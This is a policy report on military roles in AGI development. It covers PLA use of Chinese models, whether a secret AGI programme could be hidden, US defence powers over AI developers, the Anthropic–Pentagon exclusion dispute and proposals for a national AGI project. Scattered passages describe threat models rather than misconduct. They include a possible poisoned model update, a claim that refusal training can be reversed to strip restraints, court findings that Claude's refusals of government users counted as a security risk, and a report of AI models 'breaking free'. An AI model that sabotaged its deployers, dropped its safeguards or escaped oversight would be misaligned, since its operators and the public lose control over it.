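The notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. Like GenAI.mil, the projects range from office work to cyberattack, and none involves training a frontier model.

The Chinese notices also don't show that the developers work for the PLA. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them on private servers. Airbnb told the committees that it uses a customised Qwen for customer support and has never paid a Chinese developer. The PLA can also use these models without paying their developers. On the public evidence, the Pentagon's contracts with American developers are closer relationships than most of those described in the notices.

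Zhipu may be an exception. According to the committees, people associated with a cyber-intelligence bureau of the PLA visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but didn't say what the visitors discussed, which could have been anything from a software sale to joint research. The committees' chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese models in the United States, which gives them a reason to stress military links. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't see all the evidence.

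China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to bring civilian industry and the armed forces together. Mishra and colleagues add that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with state security bodies, and that in 2020 the leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as part of modernising the PLA by 2035. Many people infer from this that the PLA can do whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba can do, which is plausible for finished models, since the PLA can download those anyway. Inferring that the PLA directs what the companies train is a much larger step, because a legal power to demand help is not evidence that anyone has used it that way. Whether China's leaders want AGI at all is a separate dispute.

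American lists of "Chinese military companies" need similar care, because a listing is an official judgement about a company's ties to the military and doesn't by itself show that the company works on AGI. Moolenaar, Scott and Crawford (2025) urged the Pentagon to add more firms to the list it keeps under Section 1260H of a US defence law, citing a news report that the Pentagon had already sought to add Alibaba and Baidu. The same report also named the carmaker BYD.

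AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that shows some of the PLA's own technical work. Many of the researchers used distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one. In one case, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit wanted help with sensitive source code but could not run classified work through a foreign service, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. Other teams shrank image-processing models to fit on drones.

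Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation fellow who analysed over 60 of the papers, thinks the researchers are systematically capturing Western models' reasoning steps as well as their answers, which would make the small models more capable. But the method requires someone else to have built the larger model first, and the paper on source code, published in 2025, used an OpenAI model from 2022. The organisations doing this work are following the frontier. Public papers may be a misleading sample, though, because the PLA has good reason to keep its best work out of journals.

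### Other militaries

The evidence from elsewhere mostly concerns systems narrower than AGI. Israel has used two AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, to process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. The UK's 2022 defence AI strategy sets out principles for using AI but does not amount to work on general AI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found only three AGI projects based in Russia in 2020, although Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. They identified no military ties for any of the three, but their mainly English search may have missed some projects or ties. Mishra and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have made military AI easier for smaller states to acquire, because they can license a foreign company's model instead of paying to train their own. If so, more defence ministries will become customers, and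 few will have much reason to start an AGI project.

### Could a military hide an AGI project?

An ambitious programme might be classified, so a lack of public evidence doesn't rule one out. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had been active in 2017 but only became publicly visible later, and guessed that a similar number were invisible in 2020. The six were commercial ventures that had published little. A military training a frontier model from scratch would have much more to conceal.

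A secret PLA programme on the scale of the leading American companies would have to take a large part of China's small supply of AI chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's, and describes Chinese companies as starved of chips. If the PLA took that many, Alibaba, DeepSeek and their competitors would probably fall further behind, and outsiders would see it in the models those companies release. Those models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months, which is decent evidence against a very large hidden programme. It is weaker evidence against a medium-sized one, because nobody outside has a full count of the chips. The House Select Committee on China alleges that DeepSeek runs on Nvidia chips that US law bars from export to China, and a buyer who can get restricted chips for a company can presumably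 get them for an army.

The United States has many more chips, so a secret programme could take some without leaving the companies short. But most of the chips belong to firms that have to explain their spending to shareholders, and the military would need funding for a large purchase. Congress funds classified programmes whose details only some members see. A few billion dollars might pass through these programmes unnoticed, but $100 billion a year would distort the whole defence budget.

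Electricity use is harder to disguise. The largest AI sites now draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. They need substations, cooling equipment and large construction crews, all of which satellites can photograph and local people will notice. But a military could still hide what a site is for. If a developer trained a model for an undisclosed government customer in a data centre it already owned, the site would look the same as before.

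The Manhattan Project shows that a government can keep an enormous workforce quiet for a few years, at least in wartime. An AGI project would need far fewer people, since it could buy its chips and much of its construction from ordinary suppliers. But its specialists would mostly come from a handful of companies, where colleagues would notice if dozens of senior researchers left for jobs they couldn't discuss. A government could avoid this by having the company do the work instead of hiring away its researchers.

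This evidence suggests that a secret military programme to train frontier models from scratch is unlikely in either country, though not impossible. Secret work that builds on the companies' models is much easier and is probably under way. A military can give a model on a classified network secret data and new tools, and if it holds the weights, it can train the model further with far less computing than the original training took. The public would learn little about how the resulting model behaved or who had tested it. Basic research is even easier to hide, because a small team looking for a better training method doesn't need a gigawatt site. If AGI turns out to depend on one last discovery that takes few resources, as Levin and Maas thought possible, the physical signs would appear too late to give warning.

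Rival governments can also find out more than the public can. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project during the war. The Chinese or American government might likewise know about a rival's AGI programme that never appeared in the newspapers.

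## What powers does a defence ministry have over private AI developers?

The US Department of Defense can refuse to buy from an AI developer, bar its own contractors from using the developer's models, and push its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. In wartime it may even be able to take over a plant. These powers come from separate laws, most of them older than the companies that train frontier models. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

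| Power | Legal basis | What it can compel | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Procurement law and the contract itself | Nothing until the company signs | Only if the department orders a special version |
| Clearances | National Industrial Security Program rules | Vetting of owners, staff and buildings | Only for work done under the clearance |
| Exclusion | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Removal of a product from military systems and contracts | Only through the incentive it creates |
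| Priority orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | Acceptance and early delivery of an order | Yes for chips and computing time; doubtful for the model |
| Secrecy | Invention Secrecy Act, Executive Order 13526, Atomic Energy Act | Silence about certain information | Mostly publication |
| Takeover | A wartime seizure law, or a new act of Congress | Possession of the plant | Yes |

### Contract terms and clearances

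In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Developers normally publish a usage policy that forbids some uses of their models. Under Hegseth's clause, the law would be the only limit on how the department uses them, and the department's lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it.

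The clause concerns the use of a finished model. A contract affects training when the department wants its own version, as it did with Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic's Claude models for national security users. Courts seldom interfere with the government's choice of supplier. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide whom it deals with, though later rulings bar it from dropping a contractor merely to punish speech.

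A company also needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. The department's security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Normally, only US citizens can hold a personal clearance, so a developer that put its main training runs under these rules would have to do without many of its foreign researchers. If the department refuses a clearance, the company has little recourse, because the Supreme Court left clearance decisions largely to the executive in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

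### Exclusion from the supply chain

Congress passed the first exclusion law, section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before excluding a company, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

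The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has looser wording. It covers sabotage too, but adds the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. An excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the decision (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Neither law lets the secretary tell a developer how to train a model or stop it from selling to ordinary customers. But exclusion can have wide effects through contractors. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, advises that contractors may have to find out where they use an excluded product in government work, report it, and stop using it if the department tells them to. Whether general office work counts depends on the case, so a cautious contractor may drop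 the product everywhere.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business. Orders rated "DO" take priority over unrated orders, and those rated "DX" take priority over both. The defence secretary or his deputy reserves the DX rating for programmes of the highest national priority, such as the mine-resistant trucks that received it in 2007 for the war in Iraq. A supplier normally has to accept a rated order, and wilful refusal is a crime. The act shields suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they delay to comply.

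The clearest use of a DX order against an AI developer would be to take its computing power. Suppose a cloud company has promised a developer 50,000 chips for a training run, and the department places a DX order for 20,000 of them. The cloud company has to serve the department first, so the developer must wait or train on the remaining 30,000.

Changing the model itself would be harder. The department could order an existing model without its usage policy, but a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and a usage policy is arguably such a term. The department could instead order a model retrained to stop refusing certain tasks, but a supplier may also reject orders for things it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that the order compelled speech. No court appears to have ruled on these questions. Judges usually defer to the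 government on defence needs, so a developer couldn't count on winning.

The US Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's reporting rules for large AI models relied on this power. Congress renews the act for limited periods, so the powers it grants can lapse.

### Secrecy orders and classification

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a defence agency have the patent office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The NSA used the law against two cryptography patents in 1978. An order lasts up to a year and the government can renew it, though the inventor may claim compensation. A developer can avoid the law by not applying for a patent, and it loses little by doing so if it already keeps its training methods as trade secrets.

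Classification is also a limited threat to private research. Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A developer's own discoveries therefore cannot be classified unless the government acquires some interest in them. But if the department supplies classified data for training, the resulting weights may become classified, and the developer could then no longer use them in its ordinary products.

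Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret no matter who produces it. This could affect a developer whose model works out how to build one. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar material. Courts are otherwise very reluctant to block publication in advance. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before officials could treat AI research as they treat bomb designs, and someone would immediately challenge that law.

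### Outright takeover

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court made him give them back, ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953.

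Another law, still in force, lets the president, acting through the defence secretary, take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a military order. It applies only in war or when war is imminent, and only to plants that can make arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces. Whether a data centre counts as such a plant is untested.

If the US government took over an AI developer, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay for what it took. At its November 2026 share price, Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion, about as much as the yearly defence budget. The government would get only the buildings, chips and weights, since it can't force researchers to keep working for it. Buying a stake by agreement is far easier. In 2025, for example, the defence department arranged to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

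### The terms Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department wanted to put it on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had always been in its policy for military customers. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

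Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

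Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a boycott. The formal exclusions followed in early March, one under each of the two laws. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

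### Arguments on both sides

The department mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Michael also alleged that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one military operation, although Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, backed the department in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty the armed forces face when a vendor they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

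Michael's memo recommending exclusion went further and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence didn't support this, because Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, or even see what users type. The department later argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. But the department and its contractors test each new model before using it, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models.

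Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy either. The dispute was therefore over a written promise, and over who should decide whether a lawful use of AI is too dangerous. The department can reasonably argue that a private company isn't accountable to voters. But even if the law allows a model to be used for autonomous killing, the model could still be bad at it, and the developer may know its weaknesses best.

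Michael has since described the refused terms more broadly. On CNBC on 20 November, he said that Anthropic barred the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record of the negotiations lists only two restrictions, one on autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. He may have meant the stricter terms for ordinary commercial customers, which could affect a contractor using the standard version of Claude.

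### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two exclusions rested on different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the first exclusion and both public orders in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In her view, section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal exclusion that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

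On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. The judges relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At least one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

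The majority decided that the 2018 law does not require malice, and that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. It also found that the department acted because of the contract term, not the company's speech. The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also drew different conclusions about the department's motive from the same events.

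Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worry about how far the appeals court's reasoning could extend. For example, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might count as a supply chain risk. Every AI developer trains its own models and supplies the updates, so on this reading a defence secretary could exclude almost any developer he no longer trusted.

### How other developers responded

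Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". Still, OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons suggests the department was willing to accept some limits, though their wording may differ from what Anthropic wanted. By May, Google and others had also agreed to supply the classified networks.

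Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases. Technology trade associations and groups of former military leaders also filed in its support. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks. Companies competing for the same contracts have more reason than their employees to keep quiet.

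### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any government contractor (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Reuters and Al Jazeera). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), which is the latest court step on the public record. Unless the court acted after that, the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force in December, while the one under section 3252 remained void.

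The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic was never complete. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's cyber model Mythos in the spring, and CNBC reported that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war after talks collapsed. In his November interview, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

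### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page document commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

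The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary, so the government could not use it to fine a company for skipping an audit or to halt a training run. This was deliberate, since the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The audits could still matter if a company fears the embarrassment of failing one, or if the government later makes them a condition of its contracts.

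The Super Intelligence Force cannot compel developers either. A president can create a task force by announcement but cannot give it legal powers that Congress has not granted. Its leaders keep the powers of their own offices. They are Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the director of the federal personnel office; and Michael.

Michael's seat gives the military a direct say in policy towards the whole industry. He negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified its exclusion, so companies dealing with the force will know that a dispute with him can lead to exclusion. But he is one of several leaders, and the others are responsible for intelligence, consumer protection and the civil service.

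### China's powers over its companies

China's government has broader powers on paper. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and military intelligence bodies can request this help. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian property and facilities once it has declared a mobilisation, but must pay compensation. Neither law is specific to AI, and it is unknown how often the armed forces use them against AI developers.

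The Cyberspace Administration of China, a civilian regulator, has the clearest power over training. It reviews chatbots before public release, and developers have to train them to give politically acceptable answers. The PLA has no known equivalent power.

China differs most from the United States in its courts. Chinese judges answer to the Communist Party, so a developer could hardly expect to win a public lawsuit against the defence ministry, as Anthropic did in the United States in August. It might still delay or bargain in private, but outsiders would rarely find out. Even for an American developer, a court victory can come too late to help. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, so the exclusion stayed in force throughout.

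### Steering without owning

The Pentagon may have changed how companies train their models, even though it never told Anthropic how to train Claude. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that wants military customers has a reason to remove refusals that might annoy them, because judges have counted such refusals as evidence of a security risk. If the developer makes a separate military version, the public one may stay the same, but keeping two versions costs money, so a company might prefer to loosen the restrictions on both. It is not known whether any developer has done this.

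Secrecy makes this kind of influence hard to observe. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that AI companies would stay private while the security services worked behind a "one-way mirror", using public advances and hiding their own. It argued that the methods used to train a model to refuse harmful requests could also train it to carry them out. A secret military model could then be at least as capable as the best public one, without the public model's restraints. The post offered no evidence that such a model existed. Claude Gov partly fits the prediction because it is a separate version with looser rules, but Anthropic still gave it alignment training and kept two limits on its use.

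A military's influence also depends on how much a developer needs its business. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars and its defence-related sales by at least half. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, a record according to Adevărul, while one exclusion was still in force. A company that size can afford to refuse a military's terms, but a smaller developer that earned most of its income from defence contractors would probably have accepted Hegseth's in February, and there would have been no court record of what it gave up.

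## How likely is an AGI project led by a military?

In 2024 and 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission and a consultancy each described an American national AGI project. The three descriptions differ on who would be in charge, and none has the armed forces simply take over development, though people often cite them together as calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI".

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

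Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known forecast in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. In *The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks a government project is the only sane option.

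The US government would be in command, but Aschenbrenner doesn't expect most researchers to become military employees. He thinks the AI companies might work for the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He says the companies will merge "voluntarily", in quotation marks because he expects them to have little choice. Once the most dangerous period had passed, they could go back to developing civilian products.

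He expects scientists, executives and officials to gradually come to agree that AGI is close, until a shock prompts them to act. His examples of such a shock are AI that helps novices make biological weapons, AI that hacks critical systems on its own, and the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. He compares this to early 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than 10% of GDP on the response.

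The Covid response shows that Congress can approve enormous sums quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the government would run a single AGI project. The nearest equivalent in 2020 was Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme, in which an Army general ran operations while private companies developed, made and sold the vaccines.

A shock of roughly the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind may already have happened. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticising its AI strategy as "ad hoc". The administration chose to cooperate with the companies rather than take control of them. But a worse incident could produce a different response, and Aschenbrenner's deadline is two years away.

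The forecast is also hard to test, because "some form of" project could mean anything from a large contract to nationalisation. A fair test would count only a single programme whose goals and schedule the government sets, which excludes both contracts with eight competing suppliers and a voluntary accord.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI (Chessen and Martell).

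The commission wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies the top-priority DX rating. The secretary would therefore control who got chips first, while the companies continued to design and train the models. The commission considered competition with China reason enough to start the programme, so it set no further trigger.

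Congress has not created such a programme, but the phrase "Manhattan Project" has spread and can refer to something much more ordinary. According to CSIS, Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the call for a second Manhattan Project in July 2025 and tied it to a revival of nuclear power, which would supply the electricity. His department was later assigned the Genesis Mission, which is civilian.

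### Gladstone AI's proposal

Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year studying how a national project could succeed or fail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

Their main argument is that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States, so the American lead is worth little until the laboratories are secure. They also argue that China might know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies. Outsiders can't easily check how bad the problem is, because some passages are blacked out in the published version and much of the remaining testimony comes from unnamed insiders.

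Harris and Harris want a new data centre with security built in from the start, along with intelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. They suggest the government could nationalise the companies or contract with them. They expect the government to recognise the need suddenly, perhaps after an attack, an accident or a crisis with China. Secure buildings and supply chains take years to develop, so they want some of the work to begin even if the government never launches a full project.

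They propose overseeing the system through something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use it unchecked. This would not necessarily put the military in charge of development. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and the armed forces carry out the order, but laboratories under the civilian Department of Energy design the warheads. Aschenbrenner adds that private companies can make parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one. This division of labour would be harder to copy for AI, because developers have to run a finished model to test it.

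### The Harrigan amendment

Congress has considered asking the Pentagon directly whether it should build AGI. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, submitted a proposal to add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the fiscal 2027 bill. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, gave the job to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer or a successor, so the office's later change of name makes no difference. The initiative's main duties would be to:

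- review developers' risk frameworks, together with scientific and classified documents on AGI;
- define tiers of AGI by the capabilities that matter most for national security, such as weapons design, cyberattack, deception and AI research;
- run war games on how AGI could cause a crisis, upset existing military plans or give the United States an opportunity;
- plan how the department would work with developers and owners of computing clusters in a crisis;
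- find gaps in the department's legal powers, staff and relationships;
- work out how to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading, possibly by borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets;
- assess the value of a centralised, highly secure AGI project led by the department;
- prepare ways to protect model weights and important research insights from other states.

Only the seventh duty concerns a military-led project, and it calls for an assessment without authorising or funding the project. The assessment would cover the chain of command, the size and location of the site, staff, security, emergency plans and geopolitical effects. The text doesn't specifically require a comparison with a civilian project or with leaving the work to companies. An office that studied only how the department could run AGI development might well conclude that the department should run it.

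Harrigan defines AGI as AI systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". The domains he includes are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement. The general definition resembles most others, but the list reads more like an inventory of dangers. It is also unclear what it would mean to match a human expert at "model autonomy", which isn't a human skill. Under this definition, the Pentagon could deny that a commercial system capable of most office work was AGI because it was poor at designing weapons.

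Other parts of the proposal would build the department's expertise. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and some would spend at least 90 days at a time with leading AI companies. Every general and admiral would receive training that included AI safety and alignment. A separate team would track AGI work in China and other rival states. The defence secretary would have to report to Congress within 180 days of the law taking effect, again within another 180 days, and every year after that.

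The duties on crisis planning and legal powers may matter more than the study of a project. In an emergency, officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. If the department had written down which powers it lacked, it could quickly ask Congress for them. Applying the rules for nuclear secrets would be an especially large change, since they cover privately produced information.

### Did Congress adopt it?

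It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted Harrigan's AGI amendment. The House could consider only the amendments that its Rules Committee cleared. Submissions were numbered past 1,300, and the committee cleared a little over 300, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. An average submission therefore had roughly a one in four chance of reaching the floor. Amendments that reached the floor had much better odds, because the House considered most of them in bundles, and the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* records that the first bundle passed by voice vote.

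MeriTalk's summary of the House bill mentions a programme for reporting AI incidents but no AGI initiative. This is only weak evidence against its adoption, since the summary leaves out most of the bill. Harrigan won five amendments in committee, but the AGI text was not among them, because the committee had finished its work before that text was drafted on 16 June. The ones he described when he announced them, in Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, concerned things like equipment repair and Chinese optical fibre.

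The House passed its bill on 22 July, mostly along party lines. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, whereas MeriTalk gives 219 to 206. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version, largely because of the war with Iran. The House also attached a disputed voter-identification bill, which made agreement harder.

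Congress was still negotiating the final NDAA on 28 November (Huber 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). If Congress doesn't finish by early January, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again. The proposal would then face a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

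Even without Harrigan's text, the Pentagon must think about AGI, because Congress had already ordered it to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. But the committee versions of the 2027 bill are mainly about using AI. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a framework for getting models into service faster. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate's version would set up a department-wide system for AI agents and allow a new military command for autonomous systems.

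### Why companies will probably keep the lead

Money is the most obvious obstacle to a military project. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, but in late 2026 it was struggling to pass $350 billion in extra defence spending. That package included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $46 billion was more than three times the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomy and AI, and is the clearest sign so far that the department wants large computing resources of its own.

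The administration hoped to pass the package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that this effort is apparently at a dead end. Once Democrats take over Congress in January, Republicans won't be able to pass the package on a party-line vote. The $46 billion could return in an ordinary spending bill, but that bill would need Democratic support.

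Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) also describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year on a continuing resolution, which broadly extends the previous year's funding. Such resolutions normally forbid new programmes unless Congress makes an exception, and a military AGI project, as a very large new programme, would normally need one.

The Pentagon can raise spending on a priority very quickly. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems, received $225 million in fiscal 2026, and the department requested about $55 billion for 2027. Senator Joni Ernst gave those figures at a hearing described in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. So a small AI budget this year doesn't guarantee a small one next year. For now, the department's largest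 AI-related ambitions are for weapons.

The Pentagon's Emil Michael told the same hearing that American AI laboratories would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. He put their lead over China at six to 12 months and credited it to chips, power, innovation and the ability to raise capital. An official who believes this has good reason not to disrupt the companies. But Michael also complained that China was copying their models cheaply, and a government that thought the copying was out of control could use it to justify taking over the companies' security.

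A military would have more trouble getting researchers than chips. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and normal clearance rules would exclude them. The project Aschenbrenner describes would subject the rest to extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and many of them are rich enough to refuse. Merging all the companies would leave researchers with fewer other employers, but it wouldn't stop them from retiring or moving abroad.

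Civilian customers also make a takeover expensive. If a national project kept its best models secret, the companies would lose the sales that help pay for their data centres, and the government would have to make up the difference. To keep those sales, the project would have to run a worldwide commercial service as well as a secret laboratory.

Politicians have so far preferred to let the industry regulate itself, as in the voluntary White House Accord. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would go further by telling the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. But the bill's guidance for those contractors would be voluntary, and the companies would keep their models.

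A sufficiently frightening event might change the politics overnight, as Aschenbrenner would argue, but it wouldn't give the Pentagon a research staff or a trillion dollars of data centres. The government would still have to work through the companies. A national project would therefore most likely put existing developers under government command, with much of the same staff in the same buildings.

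### A civilian project or a supporting role for the Army

A government that wanted more control could also get it without putting the military in charge. One option is the Apollo-style programme that Chessen and Martell prefer. It would pay for safety research and infrastructure, and it would also help people use AI, for example through local offices that advise small businesses the way similar offices advise American farmers.

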